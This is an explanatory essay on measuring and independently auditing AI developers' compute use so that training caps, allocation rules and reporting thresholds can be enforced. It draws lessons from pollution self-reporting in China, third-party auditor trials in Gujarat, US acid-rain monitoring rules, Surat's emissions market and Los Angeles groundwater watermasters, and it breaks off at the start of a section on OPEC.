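# Measuring and auditing computing use independently, so that limits on AI training can be enforced

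## What must be known before a limit on computing can be enforced?

Building and running an AI system takes an enormous amount of computing, done by specialised chips in data centres. Several governments have written laws whose requirements depend on how much computing a developer uses. Some researchers want to go further and restrict computing itself, to slow the development of systems that nobody yet knows how to make safe. To enforce either kind of rule, an authority must know how much computing a company did and for what purpose. In most cases only the company knows this, so the authority must get the information another way or find good grounds for believing the company's own account.

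### Compute and its units

For most limits, compute means the computing work that AI chips do, though people also use the word for the capacity to do it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the compute behind a model to the distance a car has travelled. The car's speed would correspond to the chip's rate, in FLOP per second.

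Data centres allot chips to jobs, so they can most easily log and bill chip-hours. A chip-hour is one AI chip allotted for one hour, whether or not it is busy. Converting chip-hours to FLOP also requires the utilisation, which is the share of a chip's peak rate that a workload achieves. Nvidia's H100, a common reference point, peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic typical of training. At 40% utilisation it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP would need some 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for about 29 days. At 20% utilisation the same chip-hours would yield half the FLOP, so an auditor cannot work out how much training took place from a bill for chip time alone.

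Developers use compute for training, inference and research experiments. Training starts with pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and continues with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which improve particular abilities. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. One request uses very little compute, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts the total for a widely used model at up to several orders of magnitude more than its training. Research experiments include trial runs, tests of new methods and, increasingly, the use of AI models as research assistants. A chip runs inference both when a model helps design its successor and when it helps a customer with a tax form, so auditors need some other record to determine the purpose.

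Regulators like compute because it is physical, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that large training needs big, detectable clusters of chips, that few companies own them, and that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. But compute tracks danger only loosely. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute roughly every nine months, so a fixed number of FLOP can train a more capable model each year. Regulators therefore need to revise a limit set in FLOP regularly, even if everyone obeys it.

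### Caps, allocation rules and reporting thresholds

A cap is an upper limit on the compute that a developer may use for a purpose or in a single training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, which they imagine the United States and China leading, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues set the cap low on purpose because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so training it afresh would be illegal. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's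 *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already drawn on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties for a draft moratorium.

The limit on unmonitored chips mostly fits the limits on training. At the rate worked out above, sixteen H100s running without a break would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a hidden cluster of that size doesn't threaten the ban. But it would pass 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks, so it could be used to evade the approval requirement.

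An allocation rule governs how a company divides its compute without limiting the total. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes an example. American frontier companies would have to devote at least, say, 70% of their compute to inference for outside customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results they publish. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable, including training, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The group doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capability research, so it would require publication to give companies less reason to use the safety share for private advantage. It would start the safety share at about 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked.

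A reporting threshold sets an amount of compute above which duties apply, but does not ban exceeding it. Current laws use this form. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (2024), regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and its developer then has duties that include evaluations and incident reports. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the developers it covers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and disclose critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its original test combined 10^26 operations with more than $100 million in compute costs, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that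 the final version covers the same models as California's. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it on returning to office.

None of these laws caps compute, and the caps discussed here exist only in drafts. A developer may train at 10^27 FLOP in California or the EU if it meets the resulting duties. New York comes closest to a prohibition. Its statute, as reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. A developer of any size can meet this paperwork requirement.

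These rules differ a good deal in how precisely an enforcer must know the computing used. A rough figure is often enough for a reporting threshold. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, guesses that Anthropic trained its Claude Mythos Preview with around 10^27 FLOP, based on the company's overall supply of chips. The post found no reliable estimates for recent models. If the guess is even roughly right, the model is far above California's threshold, and it would still be above it if the guess were three times too high. But the same guess would be too rough to show whether the model complied with a cap of 10^27 FLOP.

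Allocation rules are harder still to enforce, because checking a share requires knowing the company's total compute. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and shows that 70,000 of them serve customers, which satisfies a rule requiring 70%. If it also rents 20,000 undeclared chips abroad for research, the true share is 58%, and inspecting the declared chips won't reveal this. Accurate labels matter just as much. If a company reports 5% of its compute as research and mislabels another 5% as customer service, its true research share is 10%. An error that is small relative to customer service thus doubles the share that the rule is meant to limit. The AI Futures Project also foresaw that a company might sell inference to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data and sends the data back. That inference would count as external use even though it helped the company train its own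 models, so the proposal forbids companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, and someone would have to check compliance with those bans too.

### Fourteen days at Anthropic

One company's self-imposed limit shows how little an outsider can confirm at present. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced the limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable, in effect capping that use at zero. According to Parekh's summary, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), safety and security work may go ahead, and Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) that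 the wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends and that the company may lengthen it.

To confirm that Anthropic kept to it, an outsider would need the date on which training ended, and a definition of "ended", since developers go on adjusting models after the main run. The outsider would also need a test for which models advance the frontier. A larger requirement is a list of every job that called the new model during the fortnight, on every cluster, with enough detail to tell capability research from safety research. The outsider would also need some reason to think the list complete, because no one could tell from the list alone that a cluster had been left out.

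The software blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, found nothing in Amodei's essay about anyone checking the 14 days, logging the jobs or publishing the log. Anthropic itself draws the line between the two kinds of research, though Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge it. The blog has the same complaint about the essay's second step, a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training the next model, because nobody outside had seen the original start date. Though hostile to the company, the blogger believes that some date really did move, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Liability can make a declaration more credible, but it does much less for a promise about which internal jobs ran in a given fortnight, which no investor is likely to litigate.

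Amodei would probably not dispute most of this. His essay argues for legislation, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes its line that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Mowshowitz worries that a legal duty to report would not solve the problem either, because a company could still game its risk reports if it wanted to.

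### Why a declaration weakens once a limit bites

A developer has little reason to understate its compute when no binding limit applies, and a large figure may even please investors. Under a limit, the developer gains by reporting a low total or, if the rule governs how compute is allocated, a favorable split between uses. It also holds the logs, invoices and job labels that anyone would need to correct the report.

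Let V be what a company gains by exceeding a cap, p the probability that someone detects the excess, and F what the company loses if it is detected. If only these quantities matter, the company gains from under-reporting whenever V is greater than p × F. When the company's own statement is the only evidence, p is close to zero, so even a small V is usually enough. F can also be too small to deter under-reporting. New York's amended law sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Those fines apply to transparency duties, not to a cap, but they give a sense of how large F might be. A $1 million fine would add 1% to the cost of a $100 million training run, so even certain detection would hardly deter anyone.

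The AI Futures Project thinks a large enough F might make up for a small p. With harsh penalties, it argues, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers could be enough to verify how a company divides its compute. The argument has some merit, since a large training run involves many people and any of them might talk. But an employee may see only one part of the company's computing, and a court will hesitate to impose a ruinous fine over a disputed definition. The group would still prefer auditors with extensive access inside the companies.

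Honest companies benefit from verification too. Without it, rivals cannot tell a true declaration from a false one, and a company that holds back has no assurance that others are doing the same. Anthropic has made this argument about slowdowns in general. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes a passage in which the company says that several leading laboratories would have to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to verify that the others had done so. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also holds that self-reporting does not replace external verification. It lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders could verify now or in the near future.

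Enforcing a limit on computing depends on several conditions, and a gap in any of them gives a developer room to underreport its use. The parties need an accounting rule that defines what counts, the unit and method of measurement, and the period covered. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The EU's total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and California's includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer free to choose among these definitions can report the smallest total without lying.

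The measurement then has to be independent, meaning that it is made by a person or instrument the declarant does not control. The UN board describes one version, in which the companies that supply compute would check a developer's notice of a large training run before granting access to the chips. This could work for a developer that rents its compute, but one that owns its data centre is its own supplier, so there would be no independent check.

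A neutral auditor must also compare the meter's reading with the company's declaration. An auditor is neutral if their appointment, pay and future work do not depend on the result. Even a reliable meter is of little use if the auditor hopes the company under inspection will give them next year's contract.

Enforcement also requires a decision rule, fixed in advance, for which readings count as a breach and what penalty follows, such as a fine, a halt to the run, or the loss of access to chips. The rule has to allow for measurement error. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the auditor's method can read up to 20% low. A run of 1.1 × 10^24 may then be measured as 0.88 × 10^24. If the authority accepts every reading up to the cap, a run as large as 1.25 × 10^24 can pass. If it treats a reading of 0.88 × 10^24 as a breach, it may penalize a developer who used exactly that much and stayed under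 the cap.

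## What happens when polluters measure and report their own emissions?

Environmental regulators had to deal with self-interested reporting long before anyone proposed limits on computing. A factory's operators know what it emits, the regulator mostly doesn't, and a true report can lead to a fine or a shutdown. Economists have sometimes managed to compare the reported figures with a second measurement of the same air or water. They also persuaded the regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to try new rules on randomly chosen plants. Their results show that reports can change a lot once polluters no longer control the numbers, but that little else may change if no penalty follows.

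### Officials reporting on their own cities

Before China automated its air monitoring, mostly in 2013 and 2014, city environmental bureaus collected readings from local stations and sent them to the central government, which did not check them. The central government also considered air quality when deciding which local officials to promote, so city governments, like factories that report their own emissions, had a reason to report low numbers. An official could leave out the worst days or write down a smaller figure.

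The government then connected the stations to a national network. Readings now reach the central authorities in real time, and software raises an alert when readings from neighbouring stations are inconsistent. The instruments and method for measuring PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) stayed the same, so any sudden rise in reported PM10 on the day a city joined the network most likely meant that the city had been under-reporting.

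In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) looked for such a rise by comparing readings at 654 stations in 123 cities from shortly before and after each city's switch. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which is 35% of the average level after the switch. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump. In the published version, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) describe the increase as immediate and lasting.

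Neither the new rule for daily averages nor the timing of the switch explains the jump well. The new system required 20 hours of readings for a valid daily average, up from 12, but the researchers found that this change could not have produced the rise by itself. The jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that switched on the deadline. Cities were free to switch earlier, so an official might have chosen a clean season to disguise the correction. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and reported sulphur dioxide did not change significantly. This suggests a motive, because PM10 determined a city's official pollution index more than 90% of the time, so officials gained little by understating other pollutants.

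Many cities may have reported honestly. The researchers could test 74 of them individually and found a statistically significant rise in 33, with the estimate above 75 micrograms in 12. Poorer cities and dirtier cities were more likely to have under-reported. Before automation, the central government had no easy way to tell the honest cities from the others. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, had tried to detect manipulation from the reported numbers alone, by looking for a suspicious break at the cut-off for an official "blue-sky day". They found that about half the cities had doubtful PM10 data for 2001 to 2010, and that the doubtful reports tended to fall on days when an anomaly was hardest to detect. Their test can catch figures lowered to just under the cut-off, but it misses figures that were lowered and still stayed above it.

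China improved its PM10 data without better sensors. Likewise, the detailed chip logs that data centres already keep might be good enough to enforce some limits on computing, if an outsider received them before the operator could edit them.

### Auditors whom the plants pay

A regulator without live emissions data can require an outside audit instead. Gujarat has done this since 1996, when its High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor visits three times a year, samples the plant's waste water and chimney gas, and reports the results. The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to practise.

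But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the Board to change these terms for two years, 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, about half of which they picked at random for the new terms. At those plants:

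- The researchers assigned the auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

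The remaining plants kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the researchers ordered back-checks at a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors, so they had a second reading from both groups.

Under the old terms, auditors' reports greatly understated pollution. For particulate matter from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% over it. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 28.8% of readings as compliant. About 44% of the back-check readings broke the limit, so auditors reported roughly two in three violations as compliant.

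The new terms cut the rate of false compliance by 23.4 percentage points, or about 80%, to somewhere near 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new terms. So the trial did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors. Firms that skewed their reports for a paying client reported more truthfully when the client had no say over their fee, and auditors hired by AI companies might respond similarly.

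The effect on pollution was smaller and less certain. Six months after the last audit, pollution readings at plants under the new terms were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. Nearly all of this reduction was in water pollution; the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate depended partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers limited the influence of the top 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

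The Board's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Accurate reports therefore exposed mainly the worst polluters to severe penalties, and those were the plants that cut their pollution. A plant slightly over the limit could let its auditor report accurately and keep polluting as before.

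It is harder to tell which of the four changes made the auditors more truthful, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them as a package. There is some evidence on pay for accuracy, which began only in the second year. The pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new terms then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The timing is consistent with an effect of the pay scheme, but this was not a randomised comparison, since all the auditors under the new terms started the scheme together. The other changes seem to depend on each other. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could collect a higher fee without doing any more work. Back-checks would also be less effective if plants could still pick their auditor, since a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

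These changes did not make plants take part. In both groups, roughly 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were among those not filing under the old terms. Random assignment and back-checks can correct a false report, but a plant that wants to hide its emissions may choose not to file.

### Making a gap in the record expensive

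The United States dealt with missing reports by making them costly. Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations. The government caps total emissions and issues tradable allowances, each covering one ton. The program's monitoring rules, Part 75, date from January 1993. According to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025), other emissions trading programmes have since adopted the same rules, and most plants meet them with continuous emission monitoring systems. These systems measure the concentration of gas in the stack and how fast it flows. The plant uses these measurements to calculate the mass it emits each hour.

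The plant owns and runs its monitor, so the measurement isn't strictly independent, but the rules limit what the owner can gain from that control. EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) explains these rules. The operator checks the monitor every day against a reference of known value and every quarter against gases at several concentrations. Once or twice a year, a testing team measures the stack gas with its own equipment while the plant's monitor is running. The plant usually hires that team, which creates some of the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat, although the team must follow methods that the agency prescribes.

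This test can only lead to an upward correction. Suppose the plant's monitor averages 380 parts per million (ppm) and the testers' equipment averages 400. If the difference is statistically significant, the plant must multiply its later readings by 1.05. If the monitor had averaged 420 instead, the plant could not adjust its later readings down. An owner therefore has a reason to keep the monitor accurate rather than let it drift low.

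The rules treat missing hours similarly. The federal code (eCFR, *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*) requires the owner to supply a substitute value whenever the plant burns fuel and the monitor produces no valid reading. The substitute depends on the length of the gap and on how reliable the monitor has been over the previous 8,760 operating hours, or a full year of running.

Consider a plant that emits sulphur dioxide at a steady 400 ppm, which at its rate of gas flow comes to 2 tons an hour. Its concentration monitor fails for 30 hours, during which the plant really emits 60 tons. Over the last 720 hours of valid data, suppose that the 90th percentile was 480 ppm, the 95th percentile 520 and the highest reading 600. Suppose too that the most the plant could emit with its dirtiest fuel is 1,200 ppm. The owner must then report one of these totals:

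| Hours with valid data in the past year of operation | Substitute value | Concentration | Reported emissions for the 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 90th percentile of recent readings | 480 ppm | 72 tons |
| 90% to 95% | 95th percentile of recent readings | 520 ppm | 78 tons |
| 80% to 90% | Highest recent reading | 600 ppm | 90 tons |
| Below 80% | Highest possible concentration | 1,200 ppm | 180 tons |

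The plant needs an allowance for every reported ton, so after the breakdown it needs 12 extra allowances if its record is good and 120 if its record is terrible. An honest plant isn't penalized for short gaps. If the monitor is normally reliable and fails for no more than 24 hours, the owner enters the average of the readings just before and after the gap.

The rule still leaves some room for cheating. If the plant burned dirtier coal during those 30 hours and emitted 800 ppm, it would release 120 tons and report only 72. One such outage would lower its share of valid hours by about a third of a percentage point, so it could do this a few times before moving to a harsher row of the table. Plants with scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the gas, have less room to cheat because they must show that the scrubber was working while the monitor was not, or report a much higher figure.

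At the end of the year the agency compares each plant's reported emissions with the allowances in its account. A plant that falls short owes a fine of $2,000 for every missing ton, adjusted for inflation since 1990, and must also give up the same number of tons from the next year's allowances. Under the Clean Air Act, the fine is due without any demand from the agency, and nobody has to prove intent or negotiate its size. For most of the programme's life, the fine was far higher than the price of an allowance.

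The Acid Rain Program has a weakness as evidence about measurement, though. It introduced monitors, allowances and automatic penalties together, and plants were not assigned to it at random. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulated plants usually differ a great deal from those left out, so estimates of what an emissions market achieved depend on strong assumptions. The paper's own study avoids this problem.

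### A meter without a penalty

Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked in Surat, an industrial city of 7 million people in Gujarat, with the same pollution board that had taken part in the audit trial. The board had begun requiring large coal-burning plants to install continuous monitors for particulate matter. Before any market opened, the researchers tested the monitors alone in a randomised trial and found that they had no effect on emissions.

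This is because, under the law, only samples that an inspector took in person could justify a penalty. The Board could use a monitor's readings to decide where to send inspectors, but not to fine anyone. In the earlier condition for cheating, V > p × F, the monitor raised the chance of detection (p), but the penalty (F) stayed close to zero.

In September 2019 the Board opened a market in which the readings did have consequences. The researchers randomly assigned 162 plants to the market and left 156 under the old rules. Both groups had to have monitors. The Board capped the total mass of particulates that the market plants could emit in each period of four to six weeks. It gave away permits for 80% of the cap and offered the rest at auction. Each permit covered one kilogram, and plants could trade permits.

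Every plant in the market also had to post a deposit, 200,000 rupees for most. After each period, a plant had a week to buy any permits it still lacked. If it remained short, the Board took 200 rupees from its deposit for each kilogram not covered by a permit, while permits sold for between 5 and 16 rupees per kilogram. The Board enforced these rules from the first period, when one plant emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for 1,456 and had not posted its deposit. The Board ordered the plant to close and let it reopen two weeks later, after it had posted the deposit and paid a penalty of 652,000 rupees, or 200 for each excess kilogram.

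Over ten periods, plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time. Before the market opened, only 66% of these plants had met the old limit on the concentration of particulates. The two figures measure different obligations, because a plant in the market could comply by buying permits instead of polluting less. The 99% falls to 97% without the extra permits that the Board gave to plants that were still shut after the Covid lockdown and had no readings to prove it. Plants in the market also emitted 20% to 30% less than plants under the old rules, which is more informative than the compliance figures.

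Missing data accounts for part of that range. As in the Acid Rain Program, a plant in the market had to report a high substitute value when its monitor stopped working, and the value rose as the gaps grew. These plants soon reported more regularly than the others, which faced no such penalty for missing data. The researchers replaced the punitive values with neutral estimates in their analysis, and the size of the effect depends on how they filled the gaps.

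In the first Surat trial, monitors alone did not change emissions. The second trial required monitors in both groups, so the 20% to 30% fall in emissions came from the market's other elements, which were the cap, the fines, the trading and the charge for missing data. The trial does not show how much each of these contributed. The researchers attribute the high compliance to fines that followed quickly and by a fixed formula, whereas under the old rules the Board could close a plant but did so rarely and unpredictably.

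Severe penalties don't work well without good measurement either. In the year before the audit trial, about 10% of the plants that Duflo and colleagues studied had their utilities cut off at least once, yet auditors still hid most violations. If anything, the threat of losing electricity gives a plant more reason to want a false report. Changing the auditors' incentives made the reports far more accurate, but most plants had little reason to respond because the Board seldom punished small violations. In Surat, the monitoring came first, and emissions fell only after the Board put a price on them.

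Measurement also helped the Board choose the limit. It had first set the cap at 280 tons a month by assuming that every plant ran at full capacity and emitted at the maximum legal concentration. Monitoring showed that the cap was far too high, and the Board lowered it in steps to 170 tons. Some of the fall in emissions therefore came from a stricter limit rather than from better enforcement of the old one. The first cap on computing might well be too high for the same reason if regulators based it on the number of chips that companies own.

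It is hard to rule out that the Surat result overstates the fall in emissions. The researchers measured emissions with the same monitors that determined the fines, and the plants helped calibrate them. Only plants in the market gained from a low reading. If some of them tampered with their monitors, part of the measured fall was not real. Governments still seem to find the evidence convincing. *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*, a news article on SciDev.Net, reports that Gujarat is setting up a second particulate market in Ahmedabad and that neighbouring Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide.

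### Chimneys and data centres

A chimney, like an oil well or a water pump, is easy to meter because the flow has to pass through an outlet. An inspector who doubts the monitor can put a second probe in the same stack. Next week's gas will be different, but the plant will still be running and the inspector can measure again. Once a training run ends, there is no computing left to sample. Anyone who wants to check later how much computing the run used needs records made at the time, or has to estimate it from the finished model and what is known about its training.

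The purpose of the activity matters much more for computing than for emissions. Every ton of sulphur dioxide counts against a power station's allowances, whatever the electricity is used for, while a cap on training covers only some of the FLOP that a meter on a data centre would record. A developer can also move its computing to rented facilities abroad, which a power station cannot do with its emissions.

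Regulators who can't measure what they want to limit may limit a substitute instead. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues mention an earlier market in Chile that aimed to reduce particulates but limited the capacity of boilers, because the authorities could not monitor emissions well enough. A plant that fitted a filter or changed its fuel got no credit, so the market ruled out some of the cheapest ways to reduce particulates. A limit on the number of chips a company owns would have a similar flaw. Chips are easier to count than FLOP, but the limit would treat a chip that serves customers the same as one that trains a new model.

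Back-checking 20% worked in Gujarat because the trial covered hundreds of plants, and each auditor could expect a check sooner or later. But only a few companies train the largest models, and each may do so only a few times a year. Missing four large runs out of five would defeat the purpose of a cap, so an auditor would probably have to check every one.

Copying the American rule for missing data could put an honest company over the limit just because it lost some records. If the logs for a cluster were missing, the authority could assume that every chip was training at its peak rate. In two days at 40% utilisation, 10,000 Nvidia H100s would perform about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the cap of 10^24 in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. If the logs for those two days were lost, the authority would instead count 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the cap. A lower substitute value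 would let a dishonest company hide much of a forbidden run.

Power stations don't face this dilemma because 30 hours is a tiny part of the year over which they must balance their allowances. The same cluster of 10,000 chips can use up the whole cap in about three days, so a rule for computing could allow only very short gaps. Two missing hours, counted at the peak rate, would add about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 7% of the cap.

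## Who measures when rivals share a limit?

Factories and power stations report their emissions to a regulator, which must check the reports. When competitors divide a fixed amount of something, they have their own reason to check each other, because anyone who takes more than their share harms the others. AI developers under a common limit on training would have the same reason, since a company that secretly exceeded the limit could pull ahead of those that kept to it. Water suppliers near Los Angeles and the world's oil exporters have spent decades arguing over whose figures to trust.

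### The end of a pumping race

Much of the water beneath Los Angeles County lies in basins of sand and gravel that rain slowly refills. A basin's safe yield is the average amount that flows in each year. If pumpers together take more than that, the water level falls, everyone pays more to lift the water, and seawater can seep in near the coast. In the early twentieth century, California law encouraged overpumping because a right to water depended on a record of continuous use. Nobody knew the safe yield or how much the others were pumping. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) recounts that lawyers advised their clients to pump as much as they needed and defend it in court later.

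The city of Pasadena, which took about half the water from Raymond Basin, sued the other main pumpers in 1937. Two years later the parties asked the court to let a state agency, the Division of Water Resources, establish the facts. Its engineers put the safe yield at 21,900 acre-feet a year, while the parties were taking or claiming 29,400. (An acre-foot is the water needed to cover an acre of land to a depth of one foot, about 1,230 cubic metres.) The investigation cost the parties about $53,000 in total, but it meant they did not have to fight over rival surveys.

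Most of the parties then negotiated a settlement, which the judge adopted in December 1944. The settlement started from the highest amount that each pumper had taken continuously over a five-year period before the lawsuit. It then cut every figure by the same proportion, about 31%, so that the total matched the safe yield. The California-Michigan Land and Water Company, for example, had its 521 acre-feet reduced to 359, although it had pumped more than 800 in 1937. The company appealed and lost in the state's supreme court in 1949.

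This formula gave pumpers in other basins a reason to pump more, because they realised that a court might one day base their rights on past use. A limit on computing that gave each company a share based on its past use would likewise give companies a reason to use more computing before the limit took effect.

West Basin, on the coast, was a harder case because it had about 500 parties and seawater was already advancing inland. State engineers reported in 1952 that pumpers were taking about 90,000 acre-feet a year and recommended a limit of 30,000. The large pumpers agreed instead to an interim cut of about a quarter. According to Ostrom, nobody had to cut back until the holders of at least 80% of the rights had signed, so no one risked cutting back alone. The interim agreement took effect in 1955 and the final judgment in 1961, 16 years after the lawsuit began.

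Before West Basin had a pumping limit, its pumpers had a way to get fairly honest production figures from one another. Members of their association, founded in 1946, reported their own production, and the association set both their dues and their votes in proportion to it. A member who understated its production saved money but lost influence. The stakes were low, though, and the parties needed a stronger check once the court limited pumping itself.

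### The watermaster

In each basin the court appointed a watermaster, a body that tracks how much each party pumps. At first this was the same state agency that had investigated the facts. Pumpers still metered their own wells, but in Raymond Basin the watermaster had to approve their equipment and recording methods. Ostrom adds that the watermasters could calibrate every meter and that several agencies cross-checked the records. The Raymond Basin watermaster also kept a monthly account of how much each pumper had taken and how much of its right for the year remained.

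Every pumper then received an annual report of what all the others had taken. In Raymond Basin the report named each party and gave its well locations and monthly production. Ostrom compares the result to what game theorists call common knowledge, because each pumper knew what the others were taking and knew that they could see its own use. A pumper tempted to take too much could expect its rivals to find out within a year or so. It also had less reason to cheat in self-defence, because it could see that the others were keeping to their shares.

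Publicity was sometimes enough to make a pumper comply. In the early years of the West Basin agreement, the Moneta Water Company exceeded its allocation for a couple of years in a row. The watermaster devoted several pages of an annual report to the company's activities, and Moneta soon began to comply. The watermaster left legal action to the pumpers, any of whom could ask a court to enforce the judgment. One of its officials explained in 1960 that it wanted to stay "as neutral as possible".

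Until the early 1980s the state paid half of the Raymond Basin watermaster's costs, and the pumpers paid the rest in proportion to their rights. The state then cut its share to a third, and by 1985 the pumpers were paying the whole cost, roughly $3 for every acre-foot they pumped. Ostrom reports that imported water then cost $240 an acre-foot wholesale, while groundwater cost about $134 to pump. Monitoring therefore cost pumpers about 3% of what they saved by pumping groundwater instead of buying imported water.

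A watermaster could be neutral even though the pumpers paid it and could ask the court to replace it, because no single pumper had much control over either. Each pumper's bill depended on its water right, whatever the watermaster found, and a company that wanted a more lenient watermaster would have had to persuade a judge over its rivals' objections. In Gujarat, by contrast, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and no competitor was ready to object. Raymond Basin's pumpers did replace the state agency with a board of their own representatives in 1984, but they kept hiring the agency to prepare the annual report.

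To allow for dry years, the Raymond judgment let a pumper take up to 120% of its right in one year, as long as it took no more than five times its right over five years. After more than 45 years, nobody had needed sanctions to enforce the limits. But in the first five years the parties together pumped about 3% more than their combined rights, and they tolerated overpumping by suppliers in one part of the basin until imported water reached them in 1955. In general, imported water made the limit much easier to obey. A developer that reached a cap on training compute would have no similar supply to turn to, so it would probably be more tempted to cheat.

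The city of Hawthorne, in West Basin, was harder to shame than Moneta. It refused to sign the interim agreement, and by 1960 it was pumping over 2,250 acre-feet a year more than the agreement would have allotted it. The watermaster reported this, and also that the water level beneath the city was up to 40 feet lower than in the surrounding area. Hawthorne saved at least $100,000 by pumping the extra water. It eventually cut back under the final judgment, which bound all parties whether or not they had signed. The city appealed the judgment but failed to overturn it.

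Full compliance would not have been enough to save West Basin, because the final judgment let pumpers take about 64,000 acre-feet a year, nearly double most estimates of the safe yield. Pumpers also had to pay for imported water to refill the basin and for a line of injection wells to keep the sea out. In *Public Entrepreneurship*, her dissertation on the basin, Ostrom (1965) judged that this programme had met its physical goals but still gave pumpers too little reason to consider the costs they imposed on others.

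### Whose barrels does OPEC count?

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) works with Russia and several other producers, in a group known as OPEC+, to limit oil production and support the price. A country that exceeds its quota can sell the extra barrels at a price that the others' restraint helps keep up. It therefore has a reason to underreport its production, and no court can order it to open its meters to inspection.

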